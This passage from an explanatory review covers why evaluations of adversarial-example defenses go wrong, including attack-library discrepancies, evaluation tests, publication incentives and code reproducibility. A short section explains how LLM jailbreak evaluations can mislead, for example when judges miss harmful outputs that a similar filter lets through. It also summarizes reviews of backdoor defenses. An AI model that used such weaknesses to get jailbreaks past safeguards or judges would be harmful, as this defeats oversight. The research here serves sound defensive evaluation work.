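Many readouts can separate the two classes, and some leave much more room for adversarial examples than others. Suppose a readout gives the inner points scores of up to 2 and the corner point a score of 10. If the threshold is halfway between them, an attack only has to raise the score to 6. Zimmermann's group moved the threshold 99.9% of the way toward the corner point, which would put it at 9.992 in this example.

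The test also runs a random search to measure the remaining difficulty, generally trying about as many random points as the attack makes queries. The experiments used 400 points per image, half from inside the region and half from its corners. If random search succeeds on most images, a high score for the real attack means little. With 400 points, random search would succeed on 75% of images if each point had only a 0.35% chance of being adversarial.

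Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They used 512 random CIFAR-10 images, so an attack could miss at most 25 if the test skipped none. They recommend starting with the hardest settings and making the test easier until the attack scores almost perfectly, then checking that random search does much worse. This procedure favours the attack, because almost any attack can pass if the test is easy enough, so the random-search check is essential. But they give no numerical limit for random search, which leaves researchers testing their own attack some freedom in deciding what counts as a pass.

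#### Defenses that reject inputs

A defense with a detector needs two versions of the test, because the attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. In the regular version, the planted point must get past the detector, so the test redraws the point until it does. An attack that ignores the detector can still pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything in the new two-class problem.

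The inverted version fixes this problem by reversing the detector's decision. The attack must find a point that changes the label and would be rejected by the original detector. An attack that takes the detector into account should succeed on both the original and inverted versions, and its score is the lower of the two results.

### What the test found in thirteen evaluations

The group applied the test to thirteen published defenses, three of which used detectors. Other researchers had already broken eleven of them. The remaining two were by Sarkar and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and Zimmermann's group broke both. It could therefore test a flawed original evaluation and an improved attack for each defense:

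| Attack tested | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation, flawed in all thirteen cases | 11 | 2 |
| Improved attack that broke the defense | 4 | 9 |

The original attack on Sarkar's defense found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, while the corrected attack found one for every image. The original attack on Yang's detector scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, and its replacement scored 0.99.

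Eleven out of thirteen is a good detection rate, but the sample is small. Even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 98%. The thirteen also didn't include a defense that has held up, such as adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show how often a sound evaluation of a robust model would fail the test.

#### Two flawed evaluations that passed

Sen and colleagues' evaluation of EMPIR passed Zimmermann and colleagues' test even though it gave the attack predicted labels instead of true ones. The test's two-class model labels the original image correctly by construction, so the predicted and true labels are the same and the mistake has no effect on the test. Zimmermann and colleagues compare their method to a unit test, which checks one component of a program. In EMPIR's evaluation, the attack code worked, but other code passed it the wrong labels.

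The second case was a defense by Zhang and Wang. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and the group couldn't make the test harder even with 9,999 inner points, though they suspect that many more would help. Under their own procedure, such a high random score makes the result inconclusive, so calling it a pass overstates what the test showed.

#### Four improved attacks that failed

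A failed test doesn't invalidate the adversarial examples an attack has found. Four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95 on the test, yet all four broke their defenses. Their low scores may mean that the planted examples were harder to find than the defenses' real ones, or that better attacks exist.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. The researchers who broke the defense by Pang and colleagues had written that their attack could be improved. The improved attacks on two other defenses, by Mustafa and colleagues and by Zhang and Xu, came from AutoAttack and were not adapted to those defenses. The fourth defense, by Shan and colleagues, is a detector, and a stronger attack on it may still be undiscovered.

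On Mustafa's defense, a harder test separated weak attacks from strong ones. The original PGD attack left 32.32% robust accuracy, AutoPGD left 8.16%, and FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, left 0.71%. As the group moved the threshold closer to the planted point, PGD's and AutoPGD's test scores fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0. AutoPGD was presumably the improved attack that failed. All three attacks would have passed an easier test, even though the original PGD attack overstated robust accuracy by more than 30 points.

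#### Limits

The standard test needs a linear readout, but the group adapted it to two defenses without one. Verma and Swami's defense combines several readouts, so the group trained a set of two-class readouts. Pang and colleagues' defense compares features with a fixed target vector for each class, so the group used two of those vectors as the new classes. They think the test could also be adapted to nearest-neighbour classifiers. It may be hard or impossible to build for classifiers that compare how likely an image is under a generative model of each class.

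An attack with a poorly chosen loss can also pass the two-class test and still fail on the original ten-class model. With three or more classes, increasing the cross-entropy loss can lead an attack away from an error that a margin loss would find. With two classes, both losses depend only on the gap between the two logits, so PGD moves in the same direction with either one.

### Passive checks

Other tools look for warning signs while an ordinary attack runs, without changing the model. Pintor and colleagues defined six indicators of failure for gradient-based attacks:

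- The gradient is zero or unavailable.
- The model's output changes when the same input is run again.
- The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a different point.
- The loss is still improving when the attack stops.
- The attack fools the model that supplied the gradients but not the defended one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

The AutoAttack software runs the model several times on the same images and warns if the outputs differ. In that case, the user should switch to a version that averages gradients over repeated runs. The software also reports how many images have a gradient of exactly zero.

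These warnings add almost no overhead, but each catches only a narrow range of errors. The zero-gradient warning should catch the rounding in Sabre's third release, but it would miss the second release, whose gradient was wrong but not zero. The randomness warning misses batch normalization in training mode, because running the same batch again gives the same result.

The table compares the three methods. Zimmermann and colleagues observed the binarization results for wrong labels, batch normalization and ignored detectors. The other entries are inferences from how each method works.

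| Fault | Binarization test | Six indicators | AutoAttack's two warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding that makes the gradient zero | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Non-zero gradient that points the wrong way | Caught | Probably caught | Missed |
| Randomness that makes single gradients misleading | Caught if it weakens the attack | Caught | Caught |
| Batch normalization in training mode | Caught | Uncertain | Missed |
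| Too few attack steps | Usually caught | Caught | Missed |
| Attack that ignores a detector | Caught | Probably caught | Missed |
| Predicted labels used instead of true ones | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Wrong images or averages in the final score | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The binarization test also works with attacks that don't use gradients, while most of the indicators need a record of a gradient-based search. The indicators, however, suggest what is wrong. A binarization score of 0.04 shows that an attack is failing but not why, and the group had to read Sarkar's code to find the fault.

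Newer tools automate such screening. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a framework that checks for gradient masking before running compute-intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the framework's warnings were correct. This single-author preprint is weak evidence, and the 92% doesn't measure how many masked models the screening missed.

### Whether the attack library is right

Most researchers take their attacks from a library instead of writing their own. The library's developers may have reimplemented an attack without comparing their version with the original. DeepSec's version of FGSM, for example, was much weaker than Carlini's.

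*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code, on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It left each attack's code unchanged and mostly kept the default settings. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

The benchmark wraps the model in code that counts the passes and saves the best adversarial example so far. When an attack reaches the pass limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, which stops the attack's progress without crashing the program. Saving the best example also corrects for attacks that return only their last point.

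To score an attack, the benchmark records the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, then plots robust accuracy against the budget. A strong attack makes this curve fall quickly, leaving a small area A beneath it. The best result on each image from any attack gives a reference curve with area A*. If ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, the attack's optimality is

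$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

For example, suppose clean accuracy is 0.9, ε₀ is 1, A* is 0.3 and A is 0.45. The optimality is then (0.9 − 0.45)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 75%. An attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

#### One attack at 90.9% and 26%

The largest gap that Cinà and colleagues highlight on CIFAR-10 is between two implementations of AutoPGD under the ℓ₁ norm, which limits the sum of all pixel changes. The original code reached 90.9% optimality, averaged over five models, while the version in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) reached 26%. Both versions eventually fooled the models on almost every image, but ART's needed much larger perturbations.

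They found a likely cause in the code. ART's version of AutoPGD makes five random restarts by default, while the original makes one. AutoPGD works at a fixed perturbation budget, so the benchmark runs it at up to ten budgets to find the smallest one that works. The limit of 2,000 passes leaves about 100 steps for each. With five restarts, an attack that fails at one budget can use up to five times as many passes, so ART's version may reach the limit before it has tried smaller budgets.

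A researcher who tests a defense at one fixed budget, with no limit on passes, would get a slightly stronger attack from five restarts than from one, so the extra restarts would not be a bug in the usual sense.

Restarts probably don't explain the whole gap. If they did, ART's version should fall about as far behind under the other norms. Averaging the per-model scores in the appendix of *AttackBench* gives a different picture:

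| Norm | Original AutoPGD | ART's AutoPGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 90.9% | 26% | 65 points |
| Euclidean | 92.9% | 71.5% | 21 points |
| Max-norm | 97.5% | 77.5% | 20 points |

Much of the difference seems to come from something specific to the ℓ₁ norm. The attack step is one possible cause. The steepest ℓ₁ step puts the whole change into a single colour value, which soon reaches the end of the pixel range. A specialized version of the attack, APGD-ℓ₁, spreads each step over many values. The paper's tables list the original code as APGD-ℓ₁ and ART's as plain APGD, so the comparison may involve two different algorithms. The benchmark's starting budgets also differ between norms, which could change the effect of the restarts. Running ART's version with one restart would measure that effect directly, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

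*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison's two figures without naming the norm and credits the 90.9% to another library, AdvLib. In the original paper's detailed ℓ₁ tables, AdvLib's APGD averages about 81%.

#### Other discrepancies

Rewritten code can also outperform the original. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of AutoPGD scored 95.9% under the Euclidean norm and 97% under the max-norm, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the two versions use different loss functions by default. On CIFAR-10, however, they scored within about 2 points of each other under both norms, so the loss may not be the only cause.

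A fault can also affect only one norm, so checking a library under one norm doesn't validate it for another. The Foolbox library includes a version of FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. Under the max-norm, Foolbox's version matched the original code's average optimality on the CIFAR-10 models, at about 90%. Under the Euclidean norm, its average optimality was 54%, compared with 89% for the original.

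The most serious failure in the appendix involves the AutoPGD attack in the TorchAttacks library. With the normal batch size of 128, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate still ranged from 5% to 61% depending on the model, presumably because it counted images the model already misclassified. With a batch size of 1, the attack worked, and its optimality was 98.5%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the library or from its interaction with the benchmark's wrapper.

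The optimality scores for the failed runs are also suspicious. An attack that does nothing should score about 0%, but this one scores 56–71% in the tables, so optimality scores for attacks with low success rates are unreliable. This doesn't affect the comparison between ART and the original AutoPGD, since both succeeded on nearly every image.

Cinà's group also found five programming errors, some of which crash the attack. For example, TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool can stop with an indexing error when it processes a batch. Crashes rarely lead to false robustness claims, because the researcher gets no result to publish.

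Cinà, Rony, Pintor and their colleagues write on the project's website that incorrect evaluations might have inflated published results. This is plausible, but they don't name a defense whose reported robustness would change.

#### Whether the libraries have been fixed

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison using current library versions, so it is unclear whether the discrepancies remain. The benchmark's later software package, *AttackBenchLib* by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, supports the AutoPGD attacks from both ART and TorchAttacks but doesn't report any fixes. It marks its connection to DeepRobust's DeepFool as "not functional yet" and warns that DeepRobust works only with Python 3.9 and old versions of SciPy, a scientific computing library.

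A user can check their own installation by recording the library version, looking up the default loss and number of restarts, and running both the library's attack and the original code on the same 100 images at the same budget. If one version succeeds on many images where the other fails, at least one needs attention. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both versions may contain the same mistake.

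### An order of tests

It makes sense to run the tests that need little compute first, because a longer test provides little evidence about the defense if the attack never computed a gradient.

1. **Count the forward and backward passes** for one batch, at the batch size used in the evaluation. This takes seconds and catches attacks that stop early or never start.
2. **Attack a linear model** just below and just above the budget at which its label can change. This also takes seconds, and catches wrong signs, steps that are too small and projections that exceed the budget.
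3. **Turn on the passive checks** during a short attack on the real defense. They add little to the cost and catch zero gradients, randomness and attacks that stop too early.
4. **Compare two implementations** of the attack on the same images. This costs one more attack run and catches faults in a library, as well as defaults that don't suit the evaluation.
5. **Run the binarization test.** It is the most expensive because it trains a new readout for every image and may need several rounds of tuning. Zimmermann and colleagues used about 2,500 GPU hours for all their experiments, or roughly 190 per defense. It catches attacks that work on ordinary models but are too weak for this defense. A first run on 50 images is enough to expose a score as low as 0.04.

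## Why these errors persist

Many of the checks for evaluation errors take minutes, and researchers have had a public checklist since 2019. Defenses that fail these checks still appeared at a leading security conference in 2023 and 2024. Researchers explain this mostly from experience, because few people have collected data.

### Errors that improve the result

Bugs in ordinary training often lower accuracy. If a loader mixes up the labels, the network learns badly and the researcher looks for the cause. But a bug that weakens an attack raises the measured robust accuracy, which is what the researcher hoped for, so nothing prompts them to look for a mistake.

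Authors can mistake evidence of a flawed evaluation for evidence of robustness. Verma and Swami's defense trains several networks on different yes-or-no questions about an image and picks the class that best fits the answers. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at a max-norm budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image solid grey and accuracy should be at most about 10%. Because accuracy fell as the budget grew, they called the plot "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness.

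Tramèr and colleagues traced the cause to code that took logarithms both before and after a softmax, which made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed the unnecessary operations and used a margin loss, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 fell below 20%. Restarts and a few other standard improvements reduced it to below 5%, whereas the reported accuracy was 57%.

Critics have the opposite bias, since they hope to find low robust accuracy. In November 2024, Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors reported reducing the robust accuracy of a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere to nearly zero. The defense reads an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Their attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, but each round measured the budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of the original image. In *A Note on Implementation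 Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) measured changes of about 30.5/255 after four rounds, and 20 rounds could allow up to 160/255.

Fort is one of the defense's two authors, so he had a reason to doubt the result. He found the bug when he tried to reproduce the attack, and the critics promptly acknowledged it. The attack in their corrected paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), still lowers robust accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. The paper recommends saving the attacked images and scoring them with a separate script that uses the original data and defense.

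These cases fit the explanation but don't measure how much it matters. When a bug makes a defense look worse and the authors fix it before publication, they usually leave no public record. Nobody can therefore compare how often authors catch these bugs with how often they catch bugs that make a defense look better.

### Selection

Publication can turn a moderate error rate into a high one. In a hypothetical example, researchers propose 100 defenses, of which 5 are robust. Of the 95 weak ones, 30% have a bug that hides the weakness, and researchers notice the weakness in the rest and abandon them. If every defense that looks robust is accepted, the literature gains 5 robust defenses and, on average, 28.5 weak ones, so about 85% of the published defenses are weak.

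If r is the share of proposed defenses that are robust and b is the share of the rest with a hidden weakness, the share of published defenses that are wrong is

$$\frac{b(1-r)}{r+b(1-r)}$$

The next table varies b and keeps r at 5%:

| Weak defenses with a bug that hides the weakness (invented) | Published defenses, on average | Share of them that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.5 | 85% |
| 15% | 19.25 | 74% |
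| 10% | 14.5 | 66% |
| 5% | 9.75 | 49% |

Even with a bug rate b of 5%, about half of the published defenses in this example are not robust, because so few of the proposed ones are. This happens without any author being dishonest or unusually careless. An attack that is coded correctly but too weak has the same effect as a bug, so b could include both.

Some evidence suggests that a high share of published results are wrong. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses accepted at leading machine learning conferences and lowered the accuracy of all thirteen well below what their papers claimed. If the sample had been random, this would suggest that at most about 21% of such defenses perform as claimed. They instead picked defenses to illustrate different ideas, but they did so before knowing the outcomes and reported every result.

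Reviewers do reject some weak defenses, so the example is too pessimistic about them. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says that many preprints with obvious flaws are never accepted.

### Reviewing

Reviewers usually judge a paper without running its code. Carlini argues that reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy didn't need to run code to spot problems in AI-Guardian (2023) and Sabre (2024), because both papers had impossible values in their plots. He concludes that the reviewers either couldn't do the work correctly or were too overworked to do it.

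He admits he doesn't know why these errors keep happening, but he guesses that people don't realize how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples. Even a reviewer who didn't know the field would be suspicious of a claimed proof that P = NP and ask for an expert, but he thinks reviewers don't react that way to a claimed defense. His evidence is two accepted papers, and he doesn't know how many flawed defenses the same committees rejected.

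Reviewers have understandable reasons for missing these errors, some of which Carlini gives himself. They are volunteers who often receive a stack of papers just after finishing their own submissions. There are also too few specialists. In 2020 Carlini estimated that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, had each recently received between 50 and 100 papers proposing defenses. Suppose a conference receives 75, each is assigned three reviewers at random, and half of all reviewers know how to evaluate a defense. One paper in eight, or about nine, would then have no qualified reviewer. The last two assumptions are invented, but some flawed papers could get through by luck in this way.

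More careful reading of the papers would have caught the errors in Sabre and AI-Guardian, but it wouldn't catch every bug. A batch normalization error disabled Sarkar and colleagues' attack, yet their published figures pass the usual consistency checks, so finding the error required running or reading the code.

Reviewers may also favour the claims that are least likely to be true. In his 2020 post, Carlini wrote that the only way to get a defense accepted seemed to be to claim that it works against every kind of attacker, preferably with very high accuracy, and that good papers with narrower claims got rejected. He gave no count of accepted and rejected papers, so this is only his impression, but if he is right, reviewers' preferences make the selection problem worse.

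### Rewards for checking

Carlini argues that someone who has spent six months on a defense gains little by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. He doesn't think researchers set out to do a bad evaluation. But strong attacks take time, nobody requires them, and a successful one leaves the researcher with a paper they can't publish.

An outsider who breaks a defense by correcting one line of code has no new idea to publish. Carlini himself calls his first attack on Sabre "entirely uninteresting". People who do publish such attacks often combine many in one paper, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Publishing them can also be unpleasant, and several people Carlini respects tried to talk him out of publicly criticizing the symposium.

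By 2024 he had broken more than 30 published defenses. He believed that hundreds or thousands of people could do the same, and was surprised that dozens of them weren't racing to break papers from the most prestigious conferences. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke a defense newly accepted at one of four top security conferences before he released his own attack.

In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that conferences lack a robust process for correcting the papers they accept, and that a dedicated track would reward critics more formally by giving them a reputable place to publish. They include a sample submission that criticizes a paper chosen for a talk at ICLR 2025.

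It is hard to tell how much the lack of rewards reduces checking, since nobody can count the attacks that researchers never attempted. But a small group does much of the checking, which may be a sign that the lack of rewards deters others. Carlini co-wrote the 2018 study by Athalye's group, the 2020 study of thirteen defenses, the paper on six indicators by Pintor and colleagues, and the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Much of the evidence about the field's errors therefore comes from one circle of researchers, who choose what to examine.

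### Whether evaluations have improved

Tramèr and colleagues say that the share of defenses whose authors tested them with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Carlini counted ten such defenses among the thirteen in the group's own sample. The share clearly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the studies behind these figures selected defenses in different ways.

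The adaptive attacks still weren't good enough. Authors often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that critics were partly responsible, because their papers had shown only the final successful attack, not how they found it. Tramèr's team therefore also described its own failed attempts.

Carlini had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved. He was most troubled that they failed in the same ways as before, mainly through masked gradients, although their authors had argued at length that the gradients weren't masked. He ended his post without deciding whether defenses were improving.

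Pintor and colleagues later tested six more defenses, most of them from a public leaderboard, with two versions of AutoPGD. They called all six evaluations unreliable because, on at least 2 of 10 images, the attack failed even with no limit on the perturbation. That shows a weakness in the attack, but it doesn't show that the six defenses are broken, because they didn't run a stronger attack that lowered accuracy.

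The recent evidence resembles that from 2020. The original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere used AutoAttack and passed only 60% of the binarization test. Using known methods, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues broke most of the defense's robustness on 100 CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attack a version that averages the layers' predictions, then transfer the images | 32.6% |
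| Also average the gradient over random runs | 27.5% |
| Also use more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% |

The defense's own rule for combining predictions masked the gradient, and replacing that rule caused the largest drop. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded attack, but he tested a stronger version of the defense, so his result doesn't contradict the 14% that Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues measured.

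Evaluations of backdoor defenses have similar problems. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, a 2025 review, tested 15 of these defenses against five attacks and found that they performed substantially worse than their papers claimed when tested on harder datasets and against adaptive attacks. It attributes this to weak assumptions about the attacker and overly simple datasets, which are problems of test design rather than coding errors.

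Researchers have begun re-evaluating language model defenses with stronger attacks too, according to Zhang, Guan and colleagues. But a stronger attack wouldn't expose the error they studied, in which the evaluation gives the defense information it wouldn't have when deployed.

### Language models are harder to evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that evaluation is becoming more difficult. An evaluator can check an adversarial image by measuring the perturbation and reading the predicted label. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards, are harder to check because they have no natural size limit and someone has to decide whether the model's answer is harmful.

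Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded, which introduces new scoring errors. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defense that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because the judge also misses the harmful outputs that the filter lets through.

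Attacks on language models are also harder to optimize. Automated attacks found worse cases than people did for images, but people still outperformed automated methods on language models in the studies that Rando and colleagues cite. Companies may change a hosted model without notice, so a critic can't be sure of testing the same system as the original paper. To test safeguards meant to survive retraining, the evaluator has to search over the model's weights, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions as an input. The evaluator then has more settings to choose and more room for error.

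Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism, including that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which are messier, and that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but say that the worst case has barely improved and that poor evaluations make progress difficult to track. They recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding study smaller, well-defined problems. They explain why weak evaluations may become more common, but do not count evaluation errors over time.

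### The share due to bugs

Nobody appears to have measured what share of failed defenses had a bug in the evaluation code, rather than an attack that was coded correctly but too weak. The closest figure comes from Pintor and colleagues, who re-examined seven defenses and found what they call implementation errors in two of the original evaluations. In both, PGD had discarded adversarial examples that it found during the attack.

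These cases don't give a general rate. The defenses were chosen mostly because others had already shown their evaluations to be wrong, and the category covers only this one type of coding error. Both evaluations also had other problems. In the evaluation of k-Winners Take All, the error affected 23% of the images. Correcting only this error would have lowered robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%. The full repair, which also averaged the gradient and used more steps, lowered it to 9%.

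What Tramèr and colleagues wrote about the thirteen defenses from 2020 allows another rough count. One evaluation had a clear coding error, the unstable logarithms in Verma and Swami's code. Three more are uncertain:

- **Hu and colleagues** left out the step in which PGD takes the sign of the gradient. When a model is confident, its gradient can be as small as 10⁻⁵, so the attack barely moves. They told the critics that they had meant to leave the sign out, and their paper doesn't define PGD.
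- **Mixup Inference**, which blends the input with other images, has a paper whose appendix describes averaging the gradient at each step. The code instead averaged the finished perturbations from several attacks, as the main text describes.
- **Yang and colleagues** tested a detector for altered speech recordings with an attack that sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a bug but couldn't confirm it, because the attack code wasn't public.

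That is one to four out of thirteen, or 8% to 31%. The count includes only faults that Tramèr and colleagues describe, so it may be too low. Most of the other evaluations used a poor loss or an attack that was too weak. For example, Pang and colleagues evaluated their ensemble defense with only 10 PGD steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%.

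A proper measurement would require correcting only the coding errors in a random sample of published defenses, then rerunning the original attacks before trying stronger ones. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models can break defenses, includes 40 defenses with reproducible code and would be a convenient place to start.

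## What code release has changed

Critics found the needless wrapper in Sabre and the unfrozen batch normalization layers in Sarkar and colleagues' evaluation by reading the authors' shared code. Neither paper gave enough detail to reveal its bug. Releasing code clearly makes defenses faster to attack, but it is much less clear that doing so makes evaluations more correct, because most released code doesn't run for outsiders and the committees that examine it don't look for bugs.

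### Breaking a defense from its source code

Carlini (2020), in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, recorded every keystroke of an attack on a defense due to appear at CCS, a leading security conference. The defense, by Shan and colleagues, trains hidden patterns into a network as traps. Attacks tend to move toward these patterns, and a detector checks for signs of them. Shan and colleagues gave Carlini their code, which came with a trained model.

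He measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Time (h:min) | Step | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Opens the code and sets up his tools | |
| 0:26 | Starts writing a standard PGD attack | |
| 0:44 | Matches the paper's own attack result | as published |
| 0:59 | Starts changing the loss | |
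| 1:12 | First break, confirmed on a clean copy of the code | 0.40 |
| 1:56 | Attack with a loss that switches between two modes | 0.25 |
| 2:22 | Longer run with adjusted settings | 0.017 |

An AUC of 0.017 means that the detector almost always scores the clean image as more suspicious than the adversarial one. Reversing its decisions wouldn't fix the defense, because it would then miss the ordinary attacks it used to catch.

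Carlini found no coding error in this defense and broke it with a loss that suited it better. The recording shows how quickly an expert can attack a defense when the code and weights are available. Without them, he would first have had to rebuild the defense, which can take longer than the attack. Carlini concluded that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break a defense, but he had broken many before this one, and a newcomer would probably need longer than two and a half hours.

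### How much released code runs

In its March 2025 preprint, *AutoAdvExBench* searched 612,495 papers for defenses that could be reproduced. A simple classifier and then GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 papers that might propose a defense. The researchers discarded papers without a link to code and chose by hand 211 that certainly proposed defenses and differed from one another. After a few hours of work on each, they could reproduce 46 (22%), some with help from the defense's authors.

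The drop from 1,652 to 211 doesn't measure how often researchers share code, because it also excludes papers that GPT-4o had included by mistake and near-copies of the same idea, such as the dozens of variants of adversarial training. The drop from 211 to 46 is more informative. Most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions for installing the software or training a model. The preprint explicitly doesn't claim that the papers with these failures are wrong.

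*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar rate in a broader group of papers. It covered 744 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, all of which involved training a machine learning model. Many of the same researchers then examined four smaller applied security conferences in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

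| Collection | Papers | With code or data | Ran | Gave the paper's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning papers at leading security conferences | 744 | 298 (40%) | 44% of those | 20% of those |
| All papers at four applied security conferences | 2,009 | 579 (29%) | 35% of those | about 14% of those |
| Distinct adversarial defenses | not comparable | 211 | not reported | 22% of those |

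About 8% of the papers in the first row and 3.9% of those in the second had code that an outsider could run to get the published results. A determined auditor could probably reproduce more, because Olszewski's team gave up on a program after an hour of debugging and stopped training a model after ten hours. Both rows also cover far more than adversarial defenses, including malware detectors and password tools.

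Only 17% of the 298 releases included a trained model. Without the original weights, an auditor has to train a new network, and any difference from the reported robust accuracy may come from the training. Some releases couldn't have reproduced any results. One paper claimed that its system improved performance, but its program printed only "DONE!". Another release had more than 70 files, no instructions, and a main program that was entirely commented out.

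A paper can also be incomplete even when its code is released. Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers by writing his own code from their descriptions. According to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), he succeeded with about two thirds, and whether a paper's code had been released made no significant difference. His approach is slower than running released code, but it can expose errors that a rerun would repeat. For example, someone who rebuilt Sabre from its paper would have left out the rounding step, which the paper didn't mention, and might have noticed that the results were much worse.

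Even when code runs, an outsider has to decide to examine it. The *AutoAdvExBench* preprint counts more than thirty published defenses that later work showed to be ineffective, and it found 211 distinct defenses with public code. The two counts cover different sets of papers, so their ratio would be misleading. But unless many critics test defenses and don't publish the result when the defenses hold up, nobody outside the original teams has attacked most of the 211.

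### Why a reproduced bug passes artifact review

Many conferences have a committee that examines a paper's artifacts, meaning its code, data, models and scripts. The committee awards badges, which appear with the paper. For its 2027 conference, IEEE S&P, the symposium that accepted AI-Guardian and Sabre, defines three:

- **Available:** anyone can download the artifact from a permanent archive.
- **Functional:** the artifact has documentation, includes the main components described in the paper, and runs on other people's machines.
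- **Reproduced:** the committee can use the artifact to get the paper's main results, within a tolerance. For long experiments, authors can propose a smaller version.

None of these requires the committee to check whether the experiment measures what the paper claims. If an attack has a sign error, the committee's run will repeat it and produce the same high robust accuracy. Olszewski and colleagues note the same limitation in their own study, which did not consider whether the code was correct.

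When Carlini reran DeepSec's FGSM code, he got close to the published success rate, so an artifact committee could reasonably have called the result reproduced. But his own FGSM succeeded about twice as often on the same model. In the recorded attack on the trap defense, reproducing the paper's result took 44 minutes, and a committee could have awarded a badge at that point. The break came 29 minutes later.

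Artifact review can catch a release that doesn't match its paper. Any committee member who ran Sabre's first release would have noticed that it couldn't classify unmodified MNIST digits. But with that mismatch fixed, the release could still have passed review with a faulty gradient.

A committee could add a few tests that each take minutes and need little expertise, such as attacking MNIST at a budget of 0.5 or counting the attack's backward passes. But most committees see the code only after the conference has accepted the paper, and Olszewski and colleagues point out that the committees give no feedback to the paper's reviewers.

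#### Whether the committees help

The 2023 study found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.068) in how often authors shared code before and after 2020, when USENIX Security introduced its committee. This is weak evidence that committees have no effect, because the test appears to combine all four conferences, and the other three had no committee during those years.

Artifacts that went through the USENIX committee ran more often than others, although the sample was too small for a statistical test. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites the study as finding no improvement in whether artifacts work, but the study tested statistically only whether they were available.

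In the 2025 study, artifacts that had gone through review at ACSAC, one of the applied conferences, were significantly more likely to run. At WiSec, which introduced review in the same year as ACSAC, artifacts were about as good as at the two conferences without review. Review is optional, so part of the ACSAC result may be due to people with tidy code being more willing to submit it.

A badge can also go out of date. Olszewski and colleagues followed the official instructions for 19 artifacts from USENIX Security 2022 and agreed with the committee's badges for 15. Most of the disagreements came from changed software packages or files that only the committee had permission to download. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 artifacts that had earned the highest badge. It found considerable room for improvement in how easily others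 could reuse them, according to *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an account from ISI, the research institute where the study's student author works.

### Current rules

USENIX Security has stricter rules than the other two security conferences in this table:

| Conference | Must authors share code? | When | Does a committee rerun the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
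| USENIX Security 2027 | Yes, or explain why they can't | With the submission | Only if the authors ask |
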